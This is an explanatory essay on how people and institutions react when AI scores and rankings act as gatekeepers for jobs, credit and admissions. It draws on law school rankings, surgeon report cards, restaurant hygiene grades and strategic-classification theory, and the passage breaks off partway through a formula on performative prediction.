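# How people and institutions adapt when AI assessments decide hiring, credit and admissions across countries

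## What it means for an AI assessment to act as a gatekeeper

An AI assessment is a score, ranking or recommendation about a person or institution that an artificial intelligence (AI) model produces and a decision-maker uses. Employers use these assessments to sort job applicants, lenders use them to decide who may borrow, and some universities now use them in admissions. An assessment acts as a gatekeeper when it largely determines who has a chance at a job, loan or place. People who expect to be assessed this way prepare for it, and so do the schools and employers that support them. The spread of AI assessment therefore raises the question of what people and institutions change to pass, and whether those changes make them better at what they do.

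Erin Kistler has a computer science degree from Ohio State University and about 19 years of experience in product and project management. Around December 17, 2025, she applied for two senior product manager jobs through PayPal's website. The application page's URL contained the name of Eightfold AI, a company that sells hiring software. In a class action, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, she alleges that Eightfold added data from outside sources to her application, rated her likelihood of success from 0 to 5 and gave PayPal the result for a ranked list. She also alleges that employers often discard low-ranked applicants before anyone opens their files. PayPal did not invite her to an interview. She never saw a score, and her lawyers infer from Eightfold's general practice that one existed. Eightfold denies the allegations, Bloomberg Government reports. *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA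 Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the case had reached a federal court in California by April 2026.

Outsiders can rarely trace a score from the model to the decision, but the vendor pymetrics gave researchers the data to do so. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants first played 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. A model then used their gameplay to give them a score between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 became "recommend" and scores below it became "do not recommend", although some employers preferred finer bands. The employer then chose whom to interview.

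Formally, then, a person decided, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, more than a hiring team can read, and the 41.8% that fell below the line were unlikely to get any further attention. Bommasani and colleagues assume that these applications were rejected. That assumption would be a poor one for a small firm, because in earlier work they cite on smaller applicant pools, people ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

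How much power a score has depends on what happens after it. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout* (Gecker, 2025) reports that Virginia Tech used to have two people score each of an applicant's four short essays. Since autumn 2025, a model has replaced one of them, and a second person steps in if the model and the human reader differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. A low mark from the model alone therefore cannot get an applicant rejected. The Zucker School of Medicine in New York gives its software a larger role, according to *AI will now read your medical school application*, by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). An AI system does the first reading of about 5,000 applications a year and sorts them into yes, no and further review, which leaves the admissions committee with 1,500 to 2,000 files. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) describes an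 experiment with 70,000 job applicants in which AI voice agents conducted some of the interviews but assessed no one. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and made the hiring decisions.

### Three kinds of scorer

The oldest kind of scoring system is built from past outcomes. To build a credit score, developers take the records of many earlier borrowers, including who repaid and who fell behind, and fit a formula that rates new applicants by how borrowers with similar records repaid. Hiring vendors apply the same method to a different outcome. For each client, pymetrics used the game records of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones, so a high score meant that an applicant played like the client's current employees.

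Credit models can be trained on whether borrowers repaid, but many hiring and admissions models are trained on earlier human judgments. NYU's Grossman School of Medicine trained its model on more than 14,000 applications from 2013 to 2017 and the results of human screening. Both NYU and the Zucker School judged their pilots a success because the software repeatedly reproduced human reviewers' recommendations (AAMC), but a model that does this perfectly also reproduces the reviewers' mistakes.

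A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can both write applications and score them, needs no such history. The user gives it a rubric in ordinary words. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, asked several LLMs to act as neutral evaluators and to compare a résumé with a job description on six criteria:

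- relevance of past roles
- experience in the same or a related industry
- skills
- length of experience and seniority
- match of job titles and functions
- education and certificates

Most of the models cost roughly $10 to score 1,000 applications. The researchers tested them on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, measuring the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. The best LLMs reached 0.77, and Eightfold's own model, Match Score, which was trained on outcomes, reached 0.85. That gap is weak evidence about the models now on sale, because the researchers work for Eightfold, "successful" meant that a candidate had reached an interview, offer or hire, and the LLMs dated from 2024 and 2025. The more durable finding is that an employer with no data of its own can have a working LLM scorer as soon as someone has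 written down the criteria. Because the same models also write applications, such a scorer may show self-preference, a tendency to score its own text above equivalent text from other sources.

The remaining kind, automated graders, assess a performance instead of a file. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, studied interviews in which applicants for technology jobs in the United States recorded their answers on a platform with no interviewer present. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters independently scored the same roughly 1,000 interviews. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work, and at what level, a year later. This is a better test than agreement with recruiters because it checks both sets of scores against a later outcome.

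The kinds overlap in practice. Virginia Tech's essay reader learned from past essays as well as from the scoring rubric. According to Kistler's lawyers, Match Score uses a language model to compare résumés with job descriptions, then predicts success from past cases. The kinds differ in what they require of an applicant, who must resemble people who succeeded before, satisfy written criteria, or perform well on the day.

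### Terms for what happens to the people measured

All these scorers do what sociologists call commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on one common scale. Nineteen years of product management and a new doctorate in statistics have no natural common measure, but once each is scored from 0 to 5, a recruiter can rank one above the other without saying why.

Reactivity is people's tendency to change their behaviour, for better or worse, because someone is measuring them. An applicant who learns a programming language because job advertisements ask for it is reacting, and so is one who adds the language to a résumé after an hour's tutorial. Only the second is gaming, which means raising a score without improving the quality the score is supposed to measure. Much behaviour falls in between, such as rehearsing for a recorded interview, which may teach someone to explain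 their work clearly or only to sound as if they can.

Gaming does most harm when it destroys a signal. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 account of job markets, a signal is something an applicant shows that is informative because weaker applicants find it harder to produce. A polished cover letter was a signal when writing one took skill and time. Once anyone can produce one in seconds, employers learn little from it, even if every applicant is honest.

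The best-known statement of the danger is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion slightly earlier about social programmes such as schooling and policing. He argued that the more weight officials put on a number, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to track. His second point goes further than Goodhart's. A résumé score might not only stop separating good engineers from bad ones, but also lead students to drop hard courses that it ignores, leaving them less well trained.

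Scores can also fail in the opposite way, when a wrong score becomes true because people act on it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. Suppose a model wrongly rates someone as a poor prospect. Employers pass the person over, and the resulting gap in their work history lowers their next score. If developers later retrain the model on what happened, the original error will look like a correct prediction in the data.

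Bommasani and colleagues define algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. In a polyculture, decision-makers rely on different ones. Homogenisation means that the people being assessed become more alike in what they write, study or do. A monoculture gives them a reason to converge, because the same way of presenting themselves works with many decision-makers.

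A monoculture may also lead to systemic rejection, in which every decision-maker an applicant tries rejects them, though this is not inevitable. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers firms that hire in turn from one shared ranking. The first firm takes the top candidate and the next chooses from those who remain, so someone the first firm passed over may still get a job at a later one. If there are jobs for 90% of candidates, only the bottom 10% go without. This argument depends on firms working down a list. A fixed cut-off like the one at 0.5 does not move when stronger candidates leave the pool, so under a shared cut-off a single low score can lead every decision-maker to reject an applicant.

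### How a private measure becomes a standard

A de facto standard is a measure that most decision-makers use although no law or body requires it. They first adopt it because it saves time and money. Virginia Tech received 57,622 applications for 7,000 places in one year and fell behind even with 200 essay readers. Its software can process about 250,000 essays in under an hour, and the university expects to save at least 8,000 hours of reading. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports a captioning experiment in which AI grading cost $11.67, compared with $6,480 for human graders.

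AI assessments also help their users answer complaints from rejected applicants. An admissions officer who relied on a score can say that the same test applied to everybody, instead of having to defend a personal judgment. "The AI is consistent," Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, told Gecker. A consistent score can still be inaccurate, but consistency is much easier to demonstrate than accuracy, and a measure that competitors also use is easier to defend than one nobody has heard of. AI assessments can still draw complaints and lawsuits. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill received a flood of complaints after its student newspaper revealed that AI was evaluating the grammar and style of applicants' essays. Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, must face claims that its tools unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies, according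 to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

Then each new user makes the measure more useful to the next. A credit score helps a bank describe its loans to investors only if they know the scale. At pymetrics, 12 of the games were the same for every position, and the company reused an applicant's results for later applications within 330 days, so each additional employer on the platform saved some applicants from retaking the test. More clients also mean more data. Eightfold advertises a platform that learns from more than 1.5 billion data points. Measures also spread by imitation. Espinoza said that colleagues at other colleges were watching how people reacted to Virginia Tech's system before acting themselves, and Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) describes admissions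 offices as borrowing from corporate hiring. A measure can spread widely in these ways without anyone having shown that it is the most accurate one available.

### How far this has gone by late 2026

Automated assessment is most established in consumer credit. Lenders in the United States have relied on statistical scores for decades, and lenders in many other countries use their own.

AI scoring is also common in hiring, though nobody knows exactly how common. Avery and colleagues cite estimates that more than half of US firms, and between 94% and 98% of Fortune 500 companies, use AI-based tools in recruitment. Bommasani and colleagues cite over 90% for US employers generally, counting any algorithm that screens or ranks. For gatekeeping, what matters is how often AI rejects applicants with little or no human review, and surveys from 2026 disagree most on this. Resume Genius, a company that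 helps people write résumés, found that 87% of hiring managers use AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% use it to screen résumés. In a survey by MyPerfectResume, a company in the same business, 65% said that AI automatically rejects applicants before human review, as O'Bannon reports in *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*. In another Resume Genius survey, which CPA Practice Advisor covered in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI During the Recruitment Process*, only 6% said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review.

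Wording probably explains much of the gap between 65% and 6%. A manager who writes a rule that automatically rejects everyone without a required licence may well regard it as human review. A further 19% in the Resume Genius survey said AI screens out some candidates under rules set by humans. Neither figure shows how often a model's own assessment leads to a rejection.

Admissions offices have moved more slowly. The AAMC counts "a handful" of medical schools that use or are exploring such tools, and Ruby Bhattacharya of the National Association for College Admission Counseling told Gecker that the practice is too new for anyone to know how common it is. Several uses that colleges describe, such as entering transcripts into a database, do not involve judging the applicant.

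No single model decides who is hired, given credit or admitted worldwide, though by May 2023 over 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. Assessments also cross borders. The country is on record for fewer than half of pymetrics applicants. Of those, about a third were in the United States, and many of the others were in India, Britain and Australia. But pymetrics generally built separate models for separate roles, and most of its clients were in North America. The idea of a global gatekeeper is therefore partly a projection from what has already happened on a smaller scale with credit scores, university rankings and indices that compare countries.

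### Two views of the consequences

One view is that a dominant measure distorts what it judges, because people and institutions work to raise the score until it no longer reflects the underlying quality. The opposing view is that a shared measure can reward real improvement, because people know what counts and everyone faces the same test, regardless of their connections.

Both sides can accept that people react to measurement. They disagree about how hard it is to raise a score dishonestly compared with honestly, and about whether strong candidates keep an advantage once everyone has the same writing tools. They also disagree about how many independent judges a rejected applicant can still turn to, and whether assessors notice when a measure has stopped working and replace it. Comparing countries also raises the question of whether a given score means the same thing in Lagos as in Chicago.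 The answers may differ by field, since a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, while a university never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done there.

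## The view that a dominant measure distorts what it judges

The most thorough evidence that a dominant measure distorts what it judges comes from American law schools. The magazine U.S. News & World Report published its first law school ranking in 1987 and has ranked the schools every year since 1990. The sociologist Michael Sauder told the Obermann Center (2013), a research centre at the University of Iowa, that schools did not take the rankings seriously until the mid-1990s. Sauder and a fellow sociologist, Wendy Espeland, spent more than a decade studying what happened after schools began to take them seriously.

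Their paper *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) draws on application data and 136 interviews with deans, professors, and admissions and careers staff at 70 of the roughly 190 accredited schools. By the time of their 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety*, they had interviewed more than 200 people, including students, according to its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation. The two sociologists argue that the ranking creates some of the differences between schools that it appears to measure.

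At the time of the 2007 study, 40% of a school's score came from surveys in which academics, lawyers and judges rated law schools' reputations. The rest came from selectivity (25%), graduates' success in finding work (20%) and faculty resources (15%). *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* (Frye and Ryan, 2025) breaks selectivity down into new students' median score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which made up 12.5% of the total score, their median college grades (10%) and the share of applicants the school accepted (2.5%). The magazine set the top school's score at 100 and scaled the others to it. It then ranked the top 50 schools individually and sorted the rest into three tiers.

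Nobody derived these weights from a theory of legal education, and they are a poor guide to what moved a school up or down. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) cites a 1998 analysis in which the median LSAT score alone accounted for 90% of the differences in rank. Schools with high LSAT scores also tended to have good reputations and well-paid graduates, so the median score reflected most of the other measures. It was also one of the few measures a school could change within a year.

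### How a rank can make itself true

*Rankings and Reactivity* describes four ways a rank can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The most familiar works through the reactions of outside audiences such as applicants, employers and donors. Most schools' scores are close, so a trivial change can move a school several places or into another tier. Sauder and Lancaster found that about 68% of the top 50 changed rank in a typical year, and they attributed most of this movement to chance. If applicants treat a chance fall as a real decline and go elsewhere, the school does get weaker students. An administrator whose school had dropped from the second tier to the third said, "So we get less-good students. So it just circulates."

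To measure the effect, Sauder and Lancaster compared each school with itself in different years between 1996 and 2003, which removes lasting differences between schools, such as a well-known programme in tax law. Within the top 50, a rise of one place brought nearly 19 more applications. It also added 0.18 percentage points to the share of admitted students who enrolled, and 0.13 points to the share of applicants with LSAT scores of 160 or more, on a scale from 120 to 180. A one-point rise in the share of applicants with these scores in turn predicted a gain of about half a place in a later ranking.

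These figures confirm that a loop exists but suggest that it is weak. Multiplying the last two shows that a school that gains one place by luck gains only about another 0.06 of a place through stronger applicants. The evidence is thinner lower down the list. Sauder and Lancaster found no reliable difference in applications between the third and fourth tiers across all schools, though they give the example of the University of Akron, which moved from the fourth tier to the third in 2000. It received 8% more applications the next year, while schools that stayed in the fourth tier received 5% more. Employers and donors may react more strongly than applicants, but the study did not cover them.

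Rankings may also reinforce themselves through the reputation surveys, which were the largest part of the formula, though the evidence that this happens from one year to the next is poor. Few judges or professors know much about 190 law schools, so a respondent who has to rate an unfamiliar one may rely on its previous rank. But a 2001 study that Sauder and Lancaster summarise found that reputations barely moved over time, and that a drop in rank did not lower a school's reputation score in the next survey. A slower effect would be harder to rule out, since reputations may stay stable partly because the same list appears every spring.

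The ranking also affects schools through their budgets. In *Rating the Rankings*, a short 2009 account of their research, Espeland and Sauder report that universities use ranks to divide money between departments and to reward or dismiss administrators. A school that falls may therefore lose the money it needs to recover. The pressure on individual deans can be severe. The ABA Journal reports that Nancy Rapoport did not cry from frustration when she led the University of Houston Law Center through a tropical storm that killed 22 people and flooded the school. Some years later, she wept in front of students and faculty a week after the school learned that it had dropped five places to 70th.

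Finally, schools can change to fit what the formula measures. A law school that mostly trains working adults in the evenings, many of them with modest test scores, could raise its rank by closing places to them and recruiting young graduates with high scores. It would then be a better school by the magazine's definition, and nobody looking only at the ranking could tell that its city had lost places for working adults. Unlike the other loops, this one can start without an error, as long as the definition of quality leaves something out. In 2003, 178 of 186 law deans signed a letter warning applicants that the ranking left out factors such as the quality of teaching and the diversity of students and faculty.

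### What one scale does to attention

The ranking's power also comes from commensuration, the measurement of different things on a common scale. A school that trains prosecutors for one county once had little reason to compare itself with a school that trains future law professors. The ranking made them competitors and showed how many places apart they were. It also removed context, so a low employment figure looks the same whether a school neglected its students or the local economy collapsed.

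Administrators came to judge their own work by the same ranking. One dean told Espeland and Sauder that almost every decision now began with the question "How will this affect our ranking?"

In a law school class of 200, the median LSAT score lies between the 100th and 101st scores. If the weakest student had scored ten points higher, the median would not change, but replacing a student just below the middle with one just above it might raise the median. A school that wants to climb the rankings therefore has reason to compete hard for a narrow band of applicants and care much less about the rest, although a teacher would see no educational difference between the middle of the class and either end.

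*Rankings and Reactivity* reports that law schools responded to rankings by moving money, redefining jobs and gaming the numbers. Much of the money went on trying to influence the reputation surveys. Many schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures, which they mailed only to people at other schools who might fill in the survey. Administrators admitted to Espeland and Sauder that they rarely read the brochures they received, and one dean put them straight into the recycling. Most felt they could not stop sending their own, because a school that stopped alone might fall in the rankings.

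Schools also moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high LSAT scores, which probably did more harm than the brochures. A scholarship can attract a high scorer away from a rival school, but it does not increase the number of high scorers in the country. When every school offers these scholarships, the rankings stay much the same and poorer students pay more. This is not gaming in the strict sense, because the winning school does enrol students with better scores, but the measure still distorts how schools spend their money.

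The change in jobs is clearest in careers offices. Their staff used to counsel students and build contacts with employers. After employment figures began to matter for rank, they spent much more of their time finding out what every graduate was doing. Some described a conflict of interest when a student received a poor job offer shortly before the figures were due. Waiting for a better offer might be best for the student, but accepting the poor one would let the school count the student as employed. Staff who failed to improve the figures risked losing their jobs.

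Sauder and Lancaster repeat a list of gaming tactics that the acting president of the Association of American Law Schools drew up in 2002. Law schools encouraged applications from people they would never admit, because rejecting them made the school look selective, and briefly hired their own unemployed graduates to raise the employment rate. Some moved admitted students with weak LSAT scores into part-time programmes, which counted for less. If a school with 200 entrants moves its 20 weakest, the median score shifts from about that of the 100th-strongest student to about that of the 90th, although the school teaches the same people. Other colleges used similar methods. One offered new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher for a $1 donation, to raise the share of alumni who gave.

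False reporting is the most extreme form of this distortion. *USC Heads To Trial Over Claims It Faked Rankings* (Farrington, 2026) describes a lawsuit by more than 2,000 online students of the University of Southern California's education school, who allege that inflated U.S. News ranks drove up what they paid. The trial is due to start on December 8, 2026, and no court has yet ruled on whether the claims are true.

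### Why schools could not ignore the ranking

Organisations often handle outside demands by setting up an office to produce the required paperwork while everyone else carries on as before. *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), also by Sauder and Espeland, explains why law schools could not do this. Applicants, employers and university presidents all looked at the same ranking, so no office could keep it away from the rest of the school. Because one school can rise only if another falls, a school that ignored the ranking would sink as its rivals worked on theirs. Staff also absorbed the standard. They dreaded a fall, and they celebrated a rise even when they thought the formula was nonsense.

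Refusing to supply data can also lower a school's rank, even if its teaching hasn't changed. Wooten (2026) reports in *Many Western New York high schools plunge in U.S. News rankings* that several of the region's highest-ranked high schools fell thousands of places in the magazine's list in September 2026. The state had not allowed U.S. News to receive their results in Advanced Placement exams, which test college-level work.

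Business schools had more freedom than law schools in responding to rankings. *Strength in Numbers?* (Sauder and Espeland, 2006) contrasts the two because at least five major publications ranked business schools, each with its own method. When there are several lists, a fall in one matters less, and a school can build its reputation around the list that best fits what it does. *Strategic Disclosure* (Luca and Smith) examines which rankings 240 American business schools chose to display on their websites, a choice that law schools hardly had.

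More rankings also meant more work. Many business schools employed someone to gather the data, and several offices had to approve the figures, according to Fortune's *B schools love hate relationship with rankings* (2014). The comparison with law schools is suggestive, but business schools differ in other ways. For instance, they do not prepare students for a common licensing exam, and their students usually arrive with work experience. Some of their freedom may come from those differences rather than from the number of rankers.

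### The boycott and the new formula

In November 2022 Yale's law school announced it would stop giving U.S. News its data. Harvard's did the same that day, and many other prominent schools followed. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, complained that the ranking penalised schools for supporting public-interest careers and giving aid to students in need. The magazine kept ranking the schools that left, using figures they must publish anyway to keep their accreditation. But the weights that Frye and Ryan report for the 2024 ranking show that it also changed the formula.

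| Part of the score | At the time of the 2007 study | 2024 ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity | 25% | 10% |
| Jobs and bar exam results | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty and library resources | 15% | 7% |

The new weights reduce the reward for mailing brochures and for buying LSAT scores. They increase the reward for getting graduates through the bar exam and into work, which is closer to what students pay for, but they also increase the reward for creating short-term jobs in time for the count. Ranks now move much more from year to year, even among the top 14 schools, a group that had hardly changed before. Frye and Ryan suspect that U.S. News wanted this, because schools take more notice of a rank that can change. Another possible explanation is that job results vary more from year to year than reputations do.

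Frye and Ryan argue that applicants have stopped caring about rankings. They ranked law schools by the test scores and grades of the students who enrolled, then tested whether a school that rose in U.S. News attracted a stronger class the following year. For rank changes between 2014 and 2021, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.09, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. This is the best evidence against the idea that rankings become self-fulfilling because outside audiences act on them.

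Frye and Ryan's findings do not settle the matter. Schools that fall in the rankings often respond by offering scholarships, and Frye and Ryan acknowledge that deans may reshape a class after a dip. A school that spent heavily to repair the damage would show no decline in its students, even if the ranking had determined its whole budget. The data also end before the new formula could have had much effect. If Frye and Ryan are right about applicants, however, law schools spent years distorting their budgets to impress people who paid little attention to the rankings. Schools do still care about lists of some kind. In November 2026 the University of Arkansas announced that its law school had made a "best value" top 20 for the 16th year in a row.

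### Report cards on surgeons

Medicine offers a harder test because researchers can check what happened to the patients. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for hospitals and surgeons that performed coronary bypass operations, which route blood around blocked heart arteries. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse than they were. But a surgeon can notice risks the adjustment does not cover, and the easiest way to lower a death rate is to turn away the patients most likely to die.

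David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues looked for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). Because surgeons could lower their death rates by choosing healthier patients, the researchers followed elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. They compared New York and Pennsylvania, which published report cards, with states that did not. After publication began, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, which suggests that surgeons were avoiding sick patients. Patients and hospitals became better matched, but on balance costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients.

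This is stronger evidence of harm than any interview, because it includes a comparison group and an outcome that surgeons could not improve by selecting patients. It covers only the first few years, and hospitals may have adapted since. It also shows that a careful formula is not enough to prevent the problem. The designers had foreseen that surgeons might avoid sick patients and tried to correct for it, but surgeons still had information about their patients that the formula left out.

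### How common the distortion was

Interviews show how something happens better than they show how often. A careers adviser's account of pushing a student towards a bad job makes the mechanism believable, but nobody knows how many of the 190 schools did the same. Deans who dislike the ranking may also blame it for decisions they would have made anyway. U.S. News ranked every accredited school, so there are no unranked schools to show what would have happened without the ranking. For example, Sauder and Lancaster found that a school's rank had almost no effect on its tuition, although tuition rose steadily throughout their study.

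Some of the changes were improvements. A careers office that traces every graduate gives applicants better information than one that never asks. One of the few deans who supported the ranking told the researchers that deans could once boast freely about a programme, but "now it's harder to pull the wool over people's eyes". Defenders of measurement would add that measures are meant to change behaviour. Sag (2024), in *Forward-Looking Academic Impact Rankings for U.S. Law Schools*, accepts that the U.S. News reputation surveys are badly designed but argues that applicants need some way to compare more than 190 schools. Sag would replace the surveys with data on how often other scholars cite a school's faculty.

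The law school evidence therefore shows that a dominant ranking reliably changed what administrators paid attention to and spent money on. Critics sometimes claim more than this, but whether the ranking made legal education worse overall is unknown, because nobody measured the quality of teaching before and after.

### What an AI scorer shares with the law school ranking

An AI scorer also puts unlike people on one scale and turns small differences into large consequences. At the hiring vendor pymetrics, applicants who scored 0.49 and 0.51 were almost identical, but by default only the one with 0.51 received a recommendation. When many employers use one vendor, applicants, like law schools but unlike business schools, have no rival score to point to.

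The law school ranking, however, had a published formula. A dean could work out roughly what another point on the median LSAT was worth and decide how much to pay for it. Job applicants rarely know what raises their score, and Erin Kistler, who is suing Eightfold, never saw a score. Secrecy makes both precise gaming and honest improvement harder, and it leaves people to act on rumour. LLM scorers are a partial exception, because an applicant who cannot read the employer's rubric can still ask a similar model to criticise a résumé before sending it.

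A law school's rank was also public, while an applicant's score usually goes only to the employer. Friends, donors and other employers cannot react to a score they never see, so the loops through outside audiences and reputation surveys should be weaker. A shared vendor can replace them by privately giving several employers the same assessment of an applicant. Retraining a model on past outcomes can add another loop.

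The effects that Espeland and Sauder found are more likely to appear in universities, training companies and careers services than among individual applicants. Unlike applicants, these institutions have budgets to redirect and staff to reassign, and they face the same scorers year after year. A training company that advertises its graduates' success with AI screening would have the same reason as a heart surgeon to turn away people who might worsen its results.

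Applicants would also find it harder than the law schools did to force a change. The schools knew their ranks, knew one another and held data that the magazine wanted, yet they took more than 30 years to organise a boycott. People rejected by a model usually do not know who else it rejected, and an employer with thousands of applications for a position will not notice if one applicant withdraws.

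## The view that a shared measure can reward real improvement

Defenders of shared measures accept that law schools and surgeons changed their behaviour to get better numbers. They think the purpose of a measure is to change behaviour, since a test that nobody responds to can sort people but not improve them. They argue that a measure does good when the easiest way to raise the score is to get better at the thing it measures, and that this depends on the measure's design.

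### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

A favourite example is the hygiene grades that restaurants in Los Angeles County display in their windows. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results. Inspectors already scored restaurants out of 100, taking off points for each violation, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. From January 1998 a restaurant with 90 or more received an A, one in the 80s a B and one in the 70s a C, while a restaurant with a lower score had to display the number.

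Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), studied restaurant hygiene grades using inspection results, tax records and hospital admissions. Before the grades were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, the increase with an A amounted to nearly $15,000 a year. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points, after allowing for two changes in the scoring criteria, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

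The grades also favoured improvement more than the law school ranking did, because every restaurant in the county could earn an A, whereas a law school can rise only if another falls. By the end of 1998, about 70% of the restaurants scored above 90.

Some of those scores were too generous. Before the grades were introduced, scores were spread smoothly, but afterwards an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Restaurants may have stopped cleaning once they were sure of an A, but Jin and Leslie think it more likely that inspectors overlooked a violation to spare a restaurant that would have scored 88 or 89. The hospital figures are therefore important to the argument, because lenient scoring would not reduce the number of diners who end up in hospital.

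Those figures have not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994, just before the original data began. Admissions in Los Angeles were already falling when the grades arrived, so in a comparison with the rest of the state, the end of the outbreak looked like an effect of the grades. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their restaurant grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

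Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title that the fall in hospital admissions in Los Angeles was clear compared with central and northern California, though not with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that a spreading effect should have appeared first in Los Angeles, but admissions fell across the region at once. The main source of the outbreak appears to have been one large egg ranch, which later pasteurised its eggs. Handan-Nader and Ho's explanation is more convincing, so the Los Angeles data no longer support the claim that hygiene grades made diners healthier.

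Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Customers probably did respond to the grades, but without the hospital evidence it is much harder to tell whether kitchens became cleaner or inspectors became more lenient. The correction also came late. Nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades after the 2003 study, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues found.

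Later evidence from New York City gives some support for grading. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) reports a study by Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg. After the city introduced grades, its rate of salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. But this study again compares one city with its state, and the Los Angeles dispute shows how easily some other local change can produce such a result.

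Hygiene is also unusually easy to grade because nearly every diner wants the same thing. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reports that Leslie warned a report card on health insurers might work less well, because some people want the cheapest insurer and others want the best care at any price. Insurers might also change their practices to meet criteria that do not suit them. Hiring is closer to health insurance than to hygiene in this respect, since two employers may want very different people for jobs with the same title.

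### A scorer that anticipates gaming

Computer scientists have studied the design problem in a more general form. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, start from the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. A university that used this fact in admissions would soon see parents filling their attics with unread books. The researchers describe the situation as a game in which the scorer moves first:

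1. The scorer publishes a rule *f*. For an applicant with features *x*, such as the number of books at home, *f*(*x*) is 1 if the rule accepts the applicant and −1 if it rejects them.
2. The applicant, who knows the rule, may change *x* into some other set of features *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*).
3. The scorer applies the rule to the changed features.

The applicant chooses the *y* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

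*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Call that choice Δ(*x*). Going from rejection to acceptance raises *f* from −1 to 1, a gain of 2, so an applicant will change only if the change costs less than 2. The scorer, meanwhile, wants to judge people as they were before they changed anything. If *h*(*x*) is the correct verdict on the original features, the scorer looks for the rule that maximises

Pr[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))]

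Here Pr is the probability that the rule gives the correct verdict on a randomly drawn applicant after the applicant has responded to the rule.

Suppose that students from homes with at least 100 books deserve a place, and that each extra book costs a family 0.05 on this scale. A family will buy up to 39 books, at a cost of 1.95, but not 40. If the university publishes a cut-off of 100, any family with 61 books or more can get in. If it publishes 139, only families that started with at least 100 can reach the cut-off, so the university makes no mistakes even though everyone knows the rule.

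This improves on keeping the rule secret, which Hardt and colleagues consider unreliable because outsiders can work out a rule by watching its decisions. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the estimates of the spammers' costs were somewhat wrong. The method works well when costs have a simple structure, as with books, but they proved that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rules that are only locally best, meaning no small change would improve them.

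The scorer gains only accuracy. Families that started with between 100 and 138 books have to buy more books, which nobody reads, to get the place they already deserved. Because the model treats every change as gaming, it can show how to keep a measure accurate but not how to help people improve.

### When a score changes the outcome

In practice, lenders and employers keep retraining their models on new data about the people they scored. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study where this process leads in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay.

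Let θ stand for the settings of a model, and let *D*(θ) be the population of people and outcomes that results when decision-makers use that model. *Z* is one case from the population, consisting of a person's features and what happened to them. The loss ℓ(*Z*; θ) is the size of the model's error on that case, and E means the average. The performative risk of a model is

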